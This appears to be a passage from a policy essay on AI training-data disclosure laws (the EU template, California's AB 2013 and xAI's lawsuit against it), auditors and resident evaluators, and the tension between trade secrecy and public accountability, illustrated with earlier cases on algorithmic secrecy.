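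The EU's July 2025 template for disclosing training data requires a developer to name the large public datasets it used and the websites it scraped most heavily, which for a large company means the top 10% of domains by volume. The developer must say whether it licensed data commercially, but not from whom. It gives the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one from a billion to ten trillion tokens. Competitors and scientists can learn little about the size of the training set from a range that spans a factor of 10,000. A newspaper could still find out that a developer had scraped its website, which is much of what copyright holders wanted.

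California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics it must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. Developers can give the number of data points as a range. The law doesn't require a searchable list of works, and it sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

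xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable precisely because they aren't public. It makes three constitutional claims: that the state is taking its property without compensation, that the state is compelling it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow.

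The property claim has respectable precedents. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, and that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. It also held that a company had no such claim over data it submitted knowing the government might publish them. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. AB 2013 applies to systems released as far back as January 2022, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the developers of those systems had no warning that they would have to disclose anything. xAI's claim therefore looks strongest for those older systems.

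In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. To win its property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI's argument too abstract. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than political speech, and concluded that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

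California's lawyers told the appeals court that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, which help people compare products, and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI answered that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without suing, and xAI has published one while pursuing its case. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which supports the state, argues that xAI has complied "without apparent harm to its business" (S.T.O.P. (2026)).

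This argument helps California in court but undermines some of what the law's supporters hope for. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories of data, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and gives a collection start date of around 2018. A description this general is unlikely to destroy a trade secret, but it also gives researchers little information. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief from AI researchers who warn that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination (test questions that were in the training data). They are right about the danger, but finding these problems requires searching the data itself, as David Thiel did with LAION-5B, and a summary like OpenAI's doesn't make that possible. Requiring more informative summaries would strengthen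 xAI's argument.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question because the statute's 12 topics are open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply. A win for xAI at this stage would bring only temporary relief, because the appeal concerns the refusal to block the law and the constitutional claims are still undecided.

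If the court accepts xAI's speech claim against AB 2013 on broad grounds, other laws could also be struck down. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", the most demanding constitutional test, which would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law vulnerable. One of the state's supporters told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness grounds would threaten the other laws less, and SB 53 is easier to defend against a property claim because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

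The same court recently issued a mixed ruling in another case about compelled disclosure. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The judges could similarly uphold AB 2013's disclosure requirements for some topics and not others.

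### Auditors by agreement, evaluators by law

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors will also face the same pressures as the evaluators described above unless their contracts protect them.

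In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside frontier laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A resident evaluator could ask about a redaction on the day the company made it and examine a model long before its release, which none of the state laws allows. Evaluators would also know a great deal about the company's methods, so the company would have to screen and monitor them as it does its own engineers, but it should not get to choose or dismiss them.

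David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant rules that end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain, for instance by burdening smaller competitors. This suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company drafts the rules, and the heads of several others had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But lawmakers could limit the burden to the largest developers, as California did with its revenue threshold. The objection is also no reason to think that evaluators inside a laboratory would learn less than the outsiders who now depend on an invitation.

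### Secret algorithms in courts and schools

Legal scholars debated trade secrecy and accountability well before frontier models existed. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Frank Pasquale argued that banks, credit bureaus and search companies collected ever more information about people while using secrecy law to stop people from learning about the companies. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) examines software in criminal cases and describes Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a program called COMPAS gave him a high risk score. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the program's inputs but couldn't prove how much it mattered, because the company kept secret how much weight it gave each input.

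Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' lawsuit proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district later settled.

These cases show that companies and public bodies use trade secrecy to keep out people with good reasons to look, but the cases don't fully apply to frontier models. Rodríguez needed to know how a particular formula had treated him, and he could have learned that by reading it. A citizen would learn nothing from reading a trillion weights, and publishing them would give everyone a dangerous model. The critique better supports disclosing test results, incident reports and the model's behaviour under examination than disclosing the weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which backs California against xAI, makes the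 broader argument that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know" (Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

Defenders of secrecy argue that disclosure destroys property that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create, and that it helps thieves. Both arguments are strong for weights and training recipes but much weaker for headcounts, test scores or the fact that a theft took place, though companies often make them for all of these.

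### How much confidential disclosure solves

Confidential disclosure to a regulator nearly resolves the conflict between disclosure laws and property rights in trade secrets. A secret keeps its legal protection and its value if the official who receives it must keep it confidential. The takings cases were about governments revealing secrets or using them to help competitors, and a confidential report does neither. xAI's lawsuit is about publication, and it would be much weaker against a law that sent the same information only to a regulator.

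Disclosing security plans only to a regulator does not fully protect them from theft. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. A regulator that held every frontier developer's security plans would be an obvious target for a similar attack. It could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and taking away only its conclusions. It would never need to hold model weights, since it could test models on the developer's machines.

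Confidential disclosure to regulators does the least for critics of secrecy. They have to trust that the regulator will understand what it reads and act on it, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to stop a company's internal use of a model, even if the summary they receive is alarming. The public won't learn much from anonymised annual reports either, because when a law covers only a handful of companies, officials can protect their identities only by being vague.

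A DNA-matching program used by New York City's medical examiner illustrates the benefits and limits of confidential access. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the source code under a protective order. Adams found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which the city had not disclosed. He could not have found this without access, but the order also prevented him from telling other defendants whose cases had relied on the program. They and the public could read the code only after the judge lifted the order in October 2017, at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

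An AI regulator could avoid that delay if the law treated developers' evidence separately from the regulator's findings. Developers would submit their full documents and mark the redactions they propose. The regulator would hear the company's reasons and order it to publish any passage that wasn't a trade secret or a security risk, much as judges do when a company asks to seal a court filing. The regulator would publish its own conclusions about each developer by name. The EU comes closest to this because its AI Office can get the fuller documents, but the Code leaves signatories to prepare the public summaries themselves.
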